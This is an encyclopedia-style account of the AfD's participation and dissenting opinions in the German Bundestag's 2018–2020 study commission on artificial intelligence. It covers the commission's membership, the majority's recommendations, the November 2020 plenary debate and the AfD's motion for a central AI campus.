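# The AfD's dissenting opinions in the German Bundestag's study commission on artificial intelligence, 2018–2020

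## The commission, its AfD members and how members could dissent

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. From September 2018 to October 2020, its 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts studied how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect the economy, the state and society, and drew up recommendations for lawmakers. Their final report appeared on 28 October 2020 as printed paper 19/23700. It contains the chapters that the commission adopted and 71 dissenting opinions (*Sondervoten*), signed texts in which members state where they disagree. Some came from the governing parties and some from the opposition, including members and experts of the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD).

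The AfD is a right-wing party that first won seats in the Bundestag in 2017. It was in opposition throughout the commission's work, while the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) governed in coalition.

### Why the Bundestag set up the commission

A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) advises parliament. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a printed panel discussion (Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich 2019), distinguishes it from the Data Ethics Commission and the Digital Council, which advised the government on related questions at the same time. A study commission has equal numbers of members of parliament and experts. Every parliamentary group (*Fraktion*, the members of one party or of allied parties who sit together) takes part, so the AfD had a share in the drafting.

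The commission was the governing parties' idea. In a May 2018 paper published by the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the Bavarian wing of the CDU/CSU group, they announced a motion for June and a vote before the summer break. They argued largely on grounds of competition, saying that Germany had strong companies and extensive knowledge and should now take the lead in AI innovation. Their proposed title for the commission included the words "social responsibility and economic potential". When the CDU/CSU, the SPD, the liberal FDP and the Left tabled the motion, the title also covered social and ecological potential. Anna Christmann of the Greens credited talks between the parliamentary groups for the broader remit.

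The Bundestag passed the motion on 28 June 2018. The official English summary of the final report (Bundestag, 2020) gives 26 June. This is probably the date on the motion itself, because the next motion in the numbered series has that date. That sister motion, on vocational training, is *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (Bundestag, 2018).

In the plenary record of the Bundestag (2018), Sören Bartol of the SPD began by asking, as many people were, why a commission was needed when France already had an AI centre and the German government would present the outline of its own strategy in three weeks. He answered that the whole of society needed to debate such a disruptive technology. Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU pointed to China, which in her view was developing AI based on values that Germany did not share. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP supported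 the motion but would have liked more groundwork, because Canada, Finland, Japan and others already had national strategies.

The AfD and the Greens also voted for the motion, according to *Wenn Maschinen denken*, a report in the Bundestag's weekly newspaper, Das Parlament. Uwe Kamann, the AfD's first speaker and a former IT entrepreneur, warned against Chinese social scoring. He wanted an ethical foundation for AI and an economic initiative to catch up with the United States and China. His colleague Marc Jongen wanted to carry the humanist tradition and the Christian image of man into the digital age. Members of other parties could have said much of this, and Schön called Kamann's speech good. She was answering another AfD member, Martin Hebner, who had objected that companies were already using AI and that the Bundestag was far too late. Hebner later heckled that the whole exercise was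 occupational therapy. The AfD's members therefore differed in their attitudes to the commission from the start, although the party voted for it.

Jongen complained that afternoon that nobody had asked the AfD to co-sign the motion. Schön called this false, and Tankred Schipanski, also of the CDU/CSU, insisted that the sponsors had asked every group. The record does not show who was right. The groups also disagreed about openness. The Greens wanted all meetings to be public, but the CDU/CSU and SPD voted this down. Jongen sided with the Greens, at least on the ethical discussions. Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist whom the FDP nominated as an expert, defended closed meetings on the grounds that politicians and scientists sometimes need to try out a thought without an employer watching on television. Because of the closed meetings, outsiders cannot follow much of the argument behind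 the report, and the printed dissents are the clearest public record of who disagreed with which chapter.

### Who sat for the AfD

The commission first met on 27 September 2018, as Röspel (2018) announced for the SPD in *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*. It later divided most of its work among six project groups, which each wrote part of the report. Seven AfD names are on the Bundestag's official list of the groups' members as of 12 June 2020, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020).

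| Project group | Chair | AfD participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI and business | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | Joana Cotar, Knut Löschke |
| 2. AI and government | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Left) | Peter Felser, Marc Jongen |
| 3. AI and health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | Götz Frömming, Boris Hollas |
| 4. AI and work, education and research | René Röspel (SPD) | Boris Hollas, Jörg Schneider |
| 5. AI and mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | Peter Felser, Knut Löschke |
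| 6. AI and the media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | Joana Cotar, Marc Jongen |

Cotar, Felser, Jongen, Frömming and Schneider were members of parliament, and Löschke and Hollas were the experts. Das Parlament had reported that Kamann had a good chance of a seat, but he is not on the list.

Each of the six parliamentary groups chaired one project group. Cotar, an AfD politician, chaired the one that dealt with hate speech, upload filters and political advertising. The AfD had two politicians in that project group and two in the one on government. In each of the other four, it had one politician and one expert.

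Hollas is a professor at HTW Dresden, a university of applied sciences. He returned to the Bundestag as an expert witness at the hearing recorded in its *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2024). Löschke also has the title of professor on the membership list.

Of the seven, the two experts, Löschke and Hollas, were full members of the commission. The list contains 19 experts, which accounts for every expert seat: seven for the CDU/CSU, four for the SPD and two for each of the other four groups. If the parliamentary seats were split the same way, the AfD had two of those as well, and three of its five politicians were deputies. The list does not show which three. It marks deputies only within project groups. Röspel, for example, is a deputy in group 1 and a regular member in groups 3 and 4. None of the seven from the AfD is marked as a deputy.

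### From draft to adopted text

According to Burchardt, the coordinators (*Obleute*), one from each party, first set the rough direction. The full commission then met, and smaller groups took on particular subjects. Each project group surveyed how people already used AI in its field, discussed the problems ahead and wrote recommendations. Outside experts attended meetings of the groups and the full commission. The group on government had so much to cover that it split into teams for public administration, for smart cities and open data, and for security.

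At the end of each phase, the commission published draft summaries of the groups' work. The Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* ("summary of the provisional results") from the group on work, education and research is dated 7 September 2020, about seven weeks before the final report.

The members then drew from the groups' discussions the subjects common to every field, such as data, law and ethics, and treated them together in a general report (*Mantelbericht*) that precedes the six group reports. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two commission members on the SPD side who compiled a digest for trade unionists, count 94 meetings of the commission and its groups and about 800 pages of text. Because of the pandemic, the later meetings took place largely by video, and the commission could not hold its focus groups or make a trip to Russia and Finland.

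The resulting chapters and recommendations are the majority text, and every dissent objects to some part of it. Its guiding idea is human-centred AI, under which applications should serve human well-being and dignity, and people should keep control over how they live. The majority wanted a common European strategy and technological sovereignty, meaning that Germany and Europe should depend less on foreign providers for computing power, cloud services and data. It was fairly cautious about regulation, preferring to extend the existing rules for each sector and seeing no urgent need for new liability law. The commission could not agree on whether to sort AI systems into risk classes in advance, as the Data Ethics Commission had proposed.

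In his digest with Röspel, Lothar Schröder, a commission member and former board member of the service union ver.di, checked the adopted text against 21 union demands. He found 15 met, four partly met and two missing. This scoring is his own and partisan, but it suggests that the text had moved some way from the competitive aims the governing parties started with.

### What a dissenting opinion can do

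Members who could not accept an adopted passage could write and sign a dissenting opinion naming the chapters it concerned. The opinion appeared in the same printed paper as those chapters, where other members could answer it with a reply (*Replik*).

The CDU/CSU used this route on data, a central subject of the report. In its legal recommendations, the majority wanted to keep the balance it saw between privacy and innovation in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. It proposed codes of conduct and certificates to resolve some legal doubts about AI. After five years, lawmakers would review these voluntary commitments and, if necessary, replace them with statutory rules. The majority also wanted lawmakers to consider making it a crime to deliberately trace anonymised data back to individuals.

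Sebastian Wieczorek, an expert on the CDU/CSU side, signed a dissent with eight members of parliament and five other experts. It concerns the data chapter in the report's summary and chapter 5.7 of the general report, which contains the legal recommendations. The Bundestag's English summary gives the chapter numbers and all 14 names in a footnote to the heading "Data", so readers learn at the start of the chapter that the largest parliamentary group did not fully support it. The coalition had split, with its larger partner dissenting and no Social Democrats signing.

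Dissent was thus an ordinary tool of the commission, not one used only by outsider parties. The same summary has two more such footnotes. One records a dissent by the Left Party on business and work. The other records a second CDU/CSU dissent, on the chapter about people and society and on the recommendations for media markets. None of the three footnotes records an AfD dissent.

Members also decided individually whether to sign a dissent. Of the CDU/CSU's seven experts, six signed the dissent on data, but only four signed the one on media markets. The three who did not had all worked in the media project group. Only one of the Left's two experts signed its dissent. Burchardt said that the FDP had proposed him, but that he belonged to no party and answered to himself as a scientist. A dissent known by a party's name therefore commits only its signatories, so with the AfD, too, it matters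 whether its politicians, its experts or both signed a text.

A dissenting opinion cannot change the chapter it opposes. The CDU/CSU's dissent on data had 14 signatures, but the recommendations on data protection are still in the report. The majority does not gain much power either, because its text consists of recommendations that the Bundestag is free to ignore. Mario Mieruch, a member without a parliamentary group, had warned of this in the founding debate. He said experts from the earlier commission on the internet and digital society were still complaining five years later that almost none of their proposals had led to political decisions. Under a ruling by the Bundestag's committee on procedure, a newly elected parliament can take up the report of an earlier parliament's commission only if somebody tables a motion.

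A dissent becomes a permanent part of the official record. Schröder and Röspel count six replies to the 71 dissenting opinions. Unless some of those replies addressed many dissents at once, the other members left most dissents without a printed answer.

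## What the printed dissents say

The AfD's dissenting opinions are in printed paper 19/23700, but the full text was not available for this account. The official summaries do not describe the party's dissents, so their number, signatories and reasons are missing here. The summaries show what the majority wrote on ethics, regulation, industrial policy and digital sovereignty, and sometimes name the groups that objected.

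The Bundestag's English summary footnotes three dissents, each opposing a chapter of the summary itself, and none is from the AfD. If the footnotes are complete, nobody from the AfD dissented from the summary's seven chapters, and the party's objections concern the longer reports on which the summary is based. The lack of dissent would not amount to agreement, because the summary only abridges some of those reports' recommendations.

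The project groups' provisional summaries date from December 2019 (business) and September 2020 (work, mobility and the media). Each includes a note that it gives the majority's position and that dissents will follow with the final report. The lack of an objection from an AfD member in these summaries is therefore weak evidence that the member agreed. The summaries also do not show which dissents the six printed replies answered.

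### Ethics

The commission wrote that the change in values accompanying new technology is "not bad per se", because changing values are part of how people and societies develop. It concluded that technology needs to be shaped democratically, based on an agreement about a good and just way of living, now and for future generations. The longer discussion is in chapter 6.1 of the general report, on the aims of AI ethics. Outside parliament, Hoffmann (2020) took up the point about values at the start of *Nicht besonders clever*, a critical article on AI and journalism.

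Because the rest of the passage calls for a democratic decision, the sentence does not mean that society should accept whatever values a new technology brings, though it could be read that way on its own. The commission also took human dignity, under Germany's constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as the yardstick for all policymaking, so it treated at least one value as fixed. The summary leaves open which other values may change and what should happen if citizens cannot agree on a good way of living.

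The ethics chapter is also more cautious about technology than that sentence suggests. In the extracts Schröder and Röspel chose for their digest, the majority wrote that machines can do more and more without becoming more responsible, because only humans can bear responsibility. It warned readers not to expect human learning or judgement from software just because people use those words for it. It also defended ethical principles on practical grounds, arguing that they help people accept AI and that the promised prosperity will not come without acceptance.

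Members of the business group, where Joana Cotar and Knut Löschke sat for the AfD, could not agree on whether AI systems are neutral, an "empty shell" with no values of their own. The Bundestag's *PG 1 Projektgruppenbericht* mentions the dispute but does not name the two sides. The later ethics chapter states that technology always contains the values of its developers, and especially of the people who train learning systems.

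If developers build values into a system, checking how officials use it is not enough to prevent discrimination. The majority wanted developers to apply existing research on detecting and preventing discrimination in their everyday work (chapter 3.5 of the general report), and it wanted the state to use only non-discriminatory systems. It also wanted regular checks of both the machine's result and the final human decision where equal treatment is especially important, as in access to social benefits. The commission wrote that AI can expose or reinforce the need to act against racism and gender injustice, but that parliament and government must find the political solutions.

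The proposals on gender are mostly about education. Schools and universities should interest girls and young women in computing and AI, and teacher training should draw attention to the gender imbalance. Universities should also consider specific programmes for girls and boys within computer science courses. Neither the English summary nor the summary by the group on work, education and research contains a quota. Boris Hollas and Jörg Schneider sat in that group for the AfD. The Bundestag's *PG 4 Projektgruppenbericht* records no objection to the passage on girls and women, though it records a dispute about risk levels.

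### Regulation

In chapter 4.5 of the general report, the majority asked Germany to press for a uniform EU strategy on the risks of AI, building on the European Commission's White Paper. The strategy should include certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. According to the extracts in Schröder and Röspel, the majority also opposed treating all AI systems as suspect. It said that only high-risk applications should face requirements, and that the degree of transparency should depend on how critical a system is in its particular use.

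The commission wanted rules for high-risk applications only but could not agree on sorting AI systems into risk classes in advance, so it still needed a way to decide which applications were high-risk. It proposed relying partly on the supervisory authorities that already know each sector. The group on work suggested going further by adapting the Data Ethics Commission's risk levels to the workplace and adding a way to assess a system's benefits. According to a footnote, such levels were controversial in the group and in the whole commission. The footnote includes no names, so it is unclear from it whether Hollas or Schneider objected.

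The mobility group, which included Löschke and Peter Felser for the AfD, was more concerned about the speed of development. In the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), it recommended certifying AI under the existing standards for other systems at first, so as not to slow development unnecessarily. On liability for self-driving vehicles, it wanted lawmakers to establish what the existing rules already cover before adjusting them. This is consistent with the general report, according to which there was no urgent need for new liability law (chapter 5.5). But the group also wanted lawmakers to write clear rules so that courts would rarely have to decide case by case.

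The majority was stricter about the state's own use of AI. Under the German constitution, courts must be able to review what the state does. Where officials have discretion, a court can do this only if it knows the reasons for the decision, and learning systems could not yet supply them. Chapter 5.6 of the general report therefore excludes opaque systems from discretionary decisions. Full automation is possible only where a statute expressly allows it and prescribes a fixed result once certain conditions are met. The commission wanted authorities to weigh each use of AI for public safety against the fundamental rights of the people concerned. It also asked the government to work towards a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

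In December 2019, the business group listed obstacles to collecting and processing personal data among Europe's handicaps in AI. According to a footnote, the SPD and the Greens disagreed that protecting personal data is an obstacle. By October 2020, however, the full commission wanted to keep the balance in the existing data protection rules, and the CDU/CSU dissented.

That footnote shows that a parliamentary group could object by name even in a provisional summary. The AfD did not do so here, which suggests that Cotar and Löschke found the criticism of data protection acceptable. The evidence is weak, however, because another footnote in the same summary attributes a view only to "a minority", which could include anyone.

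The media group, which Cotar chaired, was wary of automated deletion, according to the Bundestag's summary of its provisional results. The group noted that German law required large platforms to remove or block suspected illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, and that platforms used algorithms because of the volume of posts. It thought filters could not reliably recognise hate speech in borderline cases such as irony, parody or quotation. It accepted that software could sort posts beforehand, but insisted that this must not restrict free expression or block unobjectionable comments.

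The group made a similar distinction on copyright. Software can recognise a copy of a film or song even if somebody has mirrored the picture or added noise, but it cannot reliably determine whether the copy is illegal, because that depends on the context and on existing licences. The group strongly advised against the routine use of upload filters without human control and saw a risk of handing law enforcement to algorithms or private companies. The final report limits automatic deletion to content whose spread must be prevented in every conceivable context.

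These passages count against the accusation that the majority wanted machines to censor the internet. The majority did, however, want the state to intervene in the media in other ways. It proposed legal limits on the personal data that political advertisers and platforms may use for targeting. The media group wanted to modernise and strengthen the regional media authorities, and to guarantee that users can find content from public broadcasters, publishers and other quality media on all networks.

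In September 2020 it also raised the possibility of introducing a digital tax "if appropriate", alongside changes to antitrust law. The October summary described a tax on platforms' AI-based services as a useful instrument for preserving media diversity. The CDU/CSU dissented from the chapter containing this proposal. The summaries do not show whether Cotar, as chair, supported the proposal.

### Industrial policy

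The majority of the business group wanted the state to spend more on AI and to target the money better. Germany planned to spend €3 billion by 2025. The group considered this more than France or the United Kingdom but little compared with countries outside Europe. It pointed out that the Chinese city of Tianjin alone planned €12.8 billion, and the Chinese company Alibaba up to €16 billion. German firms had been slow to adopt AI. According to the group on work, 6% used it in 2020, and another 22% were testing it or planning to.

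The extra money was to go to start-ups, applied research, smaller firms and computing infrastructure. The business group proposed publicly backed funds that invest in venture capital funds, regional clusters of firms, and less bureaucracy. It suggested that smaller firms form data cooperatives, since large technology companies benefit from having far more data. It also proposed letting researchers test AI under lighter regulation at specific sites, such as a hospital or a stretch of motorway.

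Some of these proposals go well beyond improving conditions for private business. The majority wanted a central body to steer AI policy, with power to issue instructions and with indicators to measure progress. The mobility group wanted the state, as main owner of the railway company Deutsche Bahn, to make the company adopt available AI as quickly as possible. An opponent of state direction would have more reason to object to these proposals than to the funding for start-ups, but the official summaries record no such objection from the AfD.

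An unnamed minority in the business group dissented from another direction, holding that only AI that serves the common good deserves public funding, not AI as such. The majority did not accept this as a general rule but moved towards it. It wanted funding and research to follow the principles of sustainable development, proposed a "Sustainable AI" brand for systems that use little energy, and recommended ambitious "moonshot" projects that benefit society.

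According to chapter 9 of the general report, German AI research has an outstanding reputation in many areas, but the country's leading institutions are not very visible internationally. The chapter adds that pay and working conditions make it hard to attract foreign researchers and to keep those already in Germany. The majority recommended far more money, permanent support for basic research at universities, and European research centres. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021) records that the AfD complained of uncoordinated research funding in its motion for a central AI campus, tabled before the final report appeared. The motion is not a dissenting opinion, and its position on coordination is fairly close to the majority's wish for central steering.

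### Digital sovereignty

The majority wrote that Germany had little chance of shaping AI by itself and needed a European approach to technological sovereignty. To close the gaps in computing power, cloud services and data, the commission recommended building up expertise, supporting European companies and using public procurement to create demand.

In its recommendations on data, the commission used "dependence" to mean reliance on providers based outside the EU. A French cloud company would therefore count as part of the solution, although a German authority using it would still rely on a foreign supplier. Anyone who wants sovereignty for Germany in particular would have to challenge this boundary. The majority itself did not apply it everywhere, since the measures it drew from the chapter on technological sovereignty (5.1.3 of the business group's report) include a proposal to award more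 public contracts to German start-ups.

The European approach was also about values. In chapter 2.6 of the general report, the majority wanted open data laws that protect fundamental rights. It presented them as an alternative to the Chinese model, which it saw as driven by state security and control, and the American model, which it saw as heavily influenced by large internet platforms.

The main practical example of the European path was Gaia-X, a project begun by the German government to connect data infrastructure across Europe. In December 2019, the business group had not reached a final judgement on it and noted only that it needed strong partners in business and government. By September 2020, the mobility group was citing Gaia-X as a positive example of the European path, with France as Germany's partner. The group wanted Germany to push for common European standards in research, competition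 law and the use of data. Löschke sat for the AfD in both groups, and neither group's summary records an objection from him to the European path.

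## How the AfD and the other parties argued in the plenary debate

The Bundestag debated the commission's report for an hour on 5 November 2020, eight days after it appeared. The *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020), the Bundestag's verbatim minutes, lists 15 speakers: four each from the CDU/CSU and the SPD, two each from the AfD, the FDP and the Greens, and one from the Left. Peter Felser and Marc Jongen spoke for the AfD and summarised what the party had wanted from the commission. The Bundestag took note of the report without a vote. Its president, Wolfgang Schäuble, explained at the end that the parliamentary groups had already voted inside the commission and that nobody had tabled a motion.

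The fifteen speakers shared 60 minutes, or about four minutes each. The Bundestag has allotted speaking time to the parliamentary groups since 1983, as Schreiner explains in *Die Berliner Stunde* (2005), so Felser and Jongen spoke on their group's time. Their choice of topics is therefore good evidence of what the AfD wanted to stand for in public. Their omissions are much weaker evidence, because a group can have a firm view on liability law or health data without spending half a minute on it. Speeches this short also cannot replace the dissents, which are signed and give detailed reasons.

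### Felser on dependence and free speech

Felser began by saying that Germans use laptops from American firms, search with Google, shop on Amazon and argue about politics on American platforms, and that all the data from this travels through Chinese networks. He said this had not changed during the commission's work. He called Europe's complete dependence on foreign technology companies a catastrophe. Unless Europe stopped being a "digital colony", he said, little would remain of the opportunities the commission had seen in AI.

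He then listed four priorities that the AfD had brought to the commission, starting with digital sovereignty and security. Felser did not object to the value-based, human-centred European AI that the report calls for, but he argued that it could work only if Europe had its own networks and its own competitive hardware and software. The majority also wanted to depend less on foreign providers, so this is mostly a difference of degree. Felser did not specify which hardware he meant, what it would cost or who would build it, so it is hard to tell how far beyond the majority he wanted to go. He spoke of a European problem and a European path, and nothing in this part of the speech suggests that Germany should act alone.

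The second priority was an unconditional guarantee of civil rights and free expression. Felser saw a threat in AI that suppresses unwelcome statements and algorithms that shut disagreeable authors out of public debate. As an example, he said that Twitter had temporarily blocked the sitting American president the day before, on election day. Somebody from the SPD shouted that this was right. Felser called such power a dangerous weapon that he did not want in the hands of foreign corporations or "this government".

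Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU later described what seems to be the same episode. Shortly before 7 a.m. German time on 4 November, Twitter had attached a warning to a post in which Donald Trump accused his opponent of stealing the election. Durz read out the warning, which described the content as disputed and possibly misleading. He described a warning rather than a block, so Felser probably overstated his case. But Felser's worry applies to warnings too, because a company that decides which of a president's posts need one has a good deal of power over political debate.

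His last two priorities were about Germany. He described the country's scientists, technicians and engineers as its only raw material, and concluded that AI would have no future without education. He also said the *Mittelstand*, Germany's small and medium-sized firms, needed protection from the big technology companies and help in using AI. He proposed no specific measures for either priority.

Felser then said that the AfD had agreed to the final report and had attached several *Zusatzvoten*, or additional opinions. He did not identify any of them by title, chapter or signatory. The usual word is *Sondervoten*, and Felser's choice makes the texts sound like supplements to a report that the party supported. This fits his overall verdict that the report was the lowest common denominator of all the parliamentary groups and a first step on a long road, and that the task now was to put it into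 practice. He complained that the report did too little, but did not say that it went in the wrong direction.

### Jongen on jobs, benefit and surveillance

Jongen spoke more philosophically and with more alarm. He called AI fate and cited Seneca's line that fate leads the willing and drives the unwilling. He argued that since nobody could stop AI, Germany and Europe had to gain at least some ability to steer it, or the leading powers, China and the United States, would overrun them.

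He applied the same reasoning to work, arguing that AI would destroy millions of jobs, that nobody could prevent this, and that politicians should make sure as many new ones appeared, above all in Germany. He asked for tax relief and less bureaucracy for AI start-ups, and for a massive expansion of research. He also stood by the party's demand for a central AI campus, a "German MIT", which he said the other groups had rejected. He gave no source for the millions of lost jobs and no estimate of how many new ones his measures would create.

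On ethics, Jongen said the AfD group shared the consensus on human-centred AI, particularly as a contrast to China and in part to the United States. He quoted the report's definition, which includes a benefit to society, and asked who could be against that. But he worried about who gets to define the benefit. He said China's Communist Party had introduced a social credit system in 2014 and was now using AI to extend it to all citizens, authorities and companies. He saw the makings of a "dictatorship 2.0" in this system, under which, he said, people who misbehaved collected penalty points and could lose the freedom to travel or even their careers.

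Jongen then argued that Germany was not immune. Thomas Röwekamp, a CDU member of Bremen's state parliament, had recently said that the Corona-Warn-App, Germany's contact-tracing app, was falling far short of its potential and that the state should make it compulsory, with fines. Jongen saw this as a sign of "totalitarian appetite" among those in power. Michael Grosse-Brömer of the CDU/CSU called out that the comparison was crazy. Jongen answered by quoting the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said that in the worst case people would remember 2020 as the year pervasive state surveillance began with the help of digitisation. Grosse-Brömer objected that Harari had not mentioned the pandemic, although Jongen had introduced the quotation as Harari's reply to a question about the pandemic.

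The speech is weakest where it moves from China to Bremen. Röwekamp was one state politician, and his party was in opposition in Bremen at the time. A compulsory contact-tracing app would be a serious intrusion, but it would not give citizens a score. Harari was describing a worst case, which supports the fear that emergency measures might outlast the emergency but not the claim that German politicians wanted this.

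Jongen's question about what benefits society still matters without these examples, because a government sure of its own answer could use the commission's vocabulary to justify a great deal of control. The majority's commitment to human dignity and fundamental rights partly answered the question, but no speaker cited it in reply to Jongen.

Unlike Felser, Jongen did not mention the AfD's dissents. He thanked the experts and said he had learned from them. He promised that his group would welcome every way AI extended human abilities and would defend freedom and democracy against AI's dangers.

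### What the other parties answered

Apart from the hecklers, only two speakers answered the AfD by name, and both spoke more about its attitude and conduct than about its arguments.

Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU, the commission's deputy chair, spoke directly after Jongen. He grouped Jongen with Petra Sitte of the Left as a voice of mistrust, and he thought mistrust was the wrong basis for dealing with the future. He said Europeans should stop constantly talking about what they disliked in the United States and China, and build their own AI. This is a fair reply to the mood of Jongen's speech, but Sauer did not discuss whether the state might misuse AI for surveillance.

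Sauer also said that the commission had "lost" the AfD and the Left, or rather that both had taken their leave. This is misleading about the AfD. Felser had just said that his party had agreed to the report, Daniela Kluckert of the FDP confirmed it a few minutes later, and Hoffmann reported that only the Left had abstained. Sauer may have meant the dissents, since he held the Left and the AfD largely responsible for the more than 90 pages of them. But speakers from the CDU/CSU, the SPD, the FDP and the Greens also mentioned their own dissents that morning. Jan Korte of the Left interjected that giving one's own opinion was the job.

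Kluckert's charge was more damaging. She had chaired the mobility group, in which Felser and Löschke sat. She said the AfD supported the report but had practically refused to work on it, and that in her group it had not written a line or taken part in a discussion. Once the subject was specific content and not bluster, she said, the AfD was nowhere to be seen. Both AfD speakers had already had their turn, so the party's only defence was Jongen's shout of "unbelievable".

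Outsiders cannot check Kluckert's accusation because the project groups met in private. She made it only about her own group, so it does not cover others, such as Cotar's media group. It also seems to conflict with Sauer's complaint that the AfD had written too many dissents, though both could be true if AfD members kept quiet during the drafting and wrote their objections afterwards. If Kluckert was right, the lack of a recorded AfD objection in the mobility group's provisional summary is even weaker evidence that Felser and Löschke agreed with the summary.

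The better replies came from speakers who did not mention the AfD. Felser feared that platforms would suppress too much speech, while others worried about what platforms spread. Anna Christmann of the Greens said that AI could determine who saw which information or disinformation, and that her group's dissenting opinion had called for clear rules. Durz admitted that he did not know whether Twitter's warning helped. He said that researchers could not study the question properly because they lacked adequate access to the networks' data, and that the coalition wanted to add a research clause to Germany's law on illegal content on platforms. He also wanted publishers to label texts written by AI.

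These proposals would give the public more information about what platforms do, which might help Felser prove his point, but they would not protect an author whose posts an algorithm has hidden. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD came closest to common ground when she named freedom of opinion and information among her group's highest principles. Nobody responded to Felser's suspicion of the government, although an obvious reply would have been to cite the commission's own warnings against automatic deletion.

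René Röspel of the SPD, who spoke before Jongen, said that we know relatively little about how many jobs AI will change, destroy or create, and asked for more research. He also rejected balancing losses against gains. If robots replace ten forklift drivers and twenty jobs appear elsewhere, he argued, it still matters what happens to the ten. He wanted retraining for them and a stronger say for employees in how companies introduce AI. Jongen's aim of one new job for every lost one does not address this objection, and he did not discuss what would happen to the people who lose their jobs.

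Christmann drew a very different example from the pandemic than Jongen did. She said that AI could recognise Covid-19 from the sound of a cough and help to model how the disease spreads. She saw Europe's standards for data protection and fundamental rights as an opportunity to develop such tools in a trustworthy way. This is an argument for using health data under strict rules, but it leaves open whether the state may force people to take part. Nobody returned to Röwekamp's proposal after Grosse-Brömer's heckles.

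### Complaints the AfD shared with others

Felser's main complaint, dependence on foreign technology companies, was hardly controversial. Sitte doubted that individual AI products "made in Germany" could compete with the concentrated power of the data economy, and called for European cooperation and regulation. She was as critical as Jongen of total surveillance in China, and also criticized what she saw as commercial surveillance in the United States. Durz presented a reform of German competition law as a way to resist the tech giants and give many small companies access to data. Some AfD members applauded him.

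Danyal Bayaz of the Greens objected to the claim, which he sometimes heard in the debate, that Europe was equally distant from China and the United States. Europeans, he said, shared democracy and human rights with the Americans, and he wanted the next big technological project to be a joint one, perhaps on speech recognition or cancer. His objection applies to Felser, who had listed American companies and Chinese networks as parts of one problem, whether or not Bayaz had him in mind. It does not affect Felser's economic argument, because Europe would still depend on American suppliers even if they were friendly. Nobody discussed whether Europe could or should make its own competitive hardware.

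Other parties were also impatient with the slow pace of digitisation, and Bayaz gave better evidence of the problem than either AfD speaker. He said that Germany's insolvency data was more than six months old and its latest tax data sometimes dated from 2014, so politicians were basing economic decisions in the pandemic partly on outdated data. Kluckert thought that people often used ethical questions as an excuse for not deciding. She proposed that every ministry choose and introduce ten AI applications. Outside parliament, the digital industry association Bitkom had asked in September for faster implementation of earlier decisions, in *Künstliche Intelligenz gehört ins Zentrum der deutschen und europäischen Wirtschafts- und Technologiepolitik* (2020).

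The AfD took little part in the dispute about too much regulation. Jongen wanted less bureaucracy for start-ups, but neither he nor Felser mentioned risk classes. The SPD and the Left wanted stricter rules for riskier systems. Korkmaz-Emre said that an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon need different treatment. Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU opposed finely graded risk classes and wanted to regulate systems according to the context in which people use them. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP opposed any regulation in advance and compared Germany to a runner in last place who demands a speed limit for the others.

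Bitkom sided with Schön and Brandenburg. In a statement on the day the report appeared, Bitkom (2020) praised it as a reference work but described calls for separate AI regulation as completely wrong. Its president, Achim Berg, wanted technology-neutral laws, which would deal with the effects of a technology and not single out AI. For high-risk uses, he wanted lawmakers to build on the existing rules and authorities in each sector, which was close to the majority's preference for sector rules. Bitkom had itself been involved in the commission, through its executive Susanne Dehmel, who was an expert member. She and Felser appear in the photograph of the handover in the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020).

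Berg shared some of the AfD's wishes, such as more AI in the *Mittelstand* and more education, but his reasons were optimistic. He pointed out that two thirds of Germans saw AI mainly as an opportunity. In the survey Bitkom (2020) had published in September, the share was 68%, up from 62% in 2018 and 48% in 2017. Schön also cited a rise to two thirds, from about half when the commission began. If she was using the same survey, her starting point was the 2017 figure, and most of the rise came before the commission had met.

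Data protection divided the speakers too. Berg wanted to replace the principle of collecting as little data as possible with data availability and "data sovereignty", and Schön spoke of moving from sparing to careful use of data. Korkmaz-Emre defended the existing EU rules and said she had been astonished by proposals in several dissents to delete two of the rules' principles, data minimisation and the requirement to use data only for a stated purpose. She did not say who had written these dissents. Neither Felser nor Jongen mentioned the rules, so the debate does not show whether any of the dissents came from the AfD.

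## The AfD's motions, questions and votes on AI

Felser and Jongen made few specific proposals in the plenary debate, but the AfD's motions contain many more. The motions are also better evidence of the parliamentary group's position than a dissenting opinion, because a motion comes from the whole group.

### A central AI campus

Jongen's "German MIT" came from a motion by Jongen, Frömming and colleagues that the Bundestag first debated on 17 September 2020, while the commission was finishing its report. All of the AfD's five politicians in the commission except Schneider signed the motion. The education committee discussed it together with the commission's report on 18 November, and the Bundestag's *Jetzt einen zentralen KI-Campus als Leuchtturmprojekt gründen* (2021) records what each group said.

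The AfD argued that Germany had no coherent plan for AI, partly because state research funding was uncoordinated. It described the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) as the largest center of its kind in the world by staff and outside funding. But the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had set aside $1 billion for a new AI park, and Beijing was building one for $2 billion. The AfD called this a kind of arms race and described the German government's funding as half-hearted.

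The AfD's best argument was that the government had settled on decentralised funding after consulting experts from various research institutions, and that decentralised institutions would predictably recommend decentralised funding. This is a good reason to distrust the consultation, but it does not show that one large campus would do better. In support of a campus, the AfD argued that new insights across disciplines often come from informal conversations, which need people in the same place. It also cited the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had called for a flagship whose name would attract top researchers from abroad.

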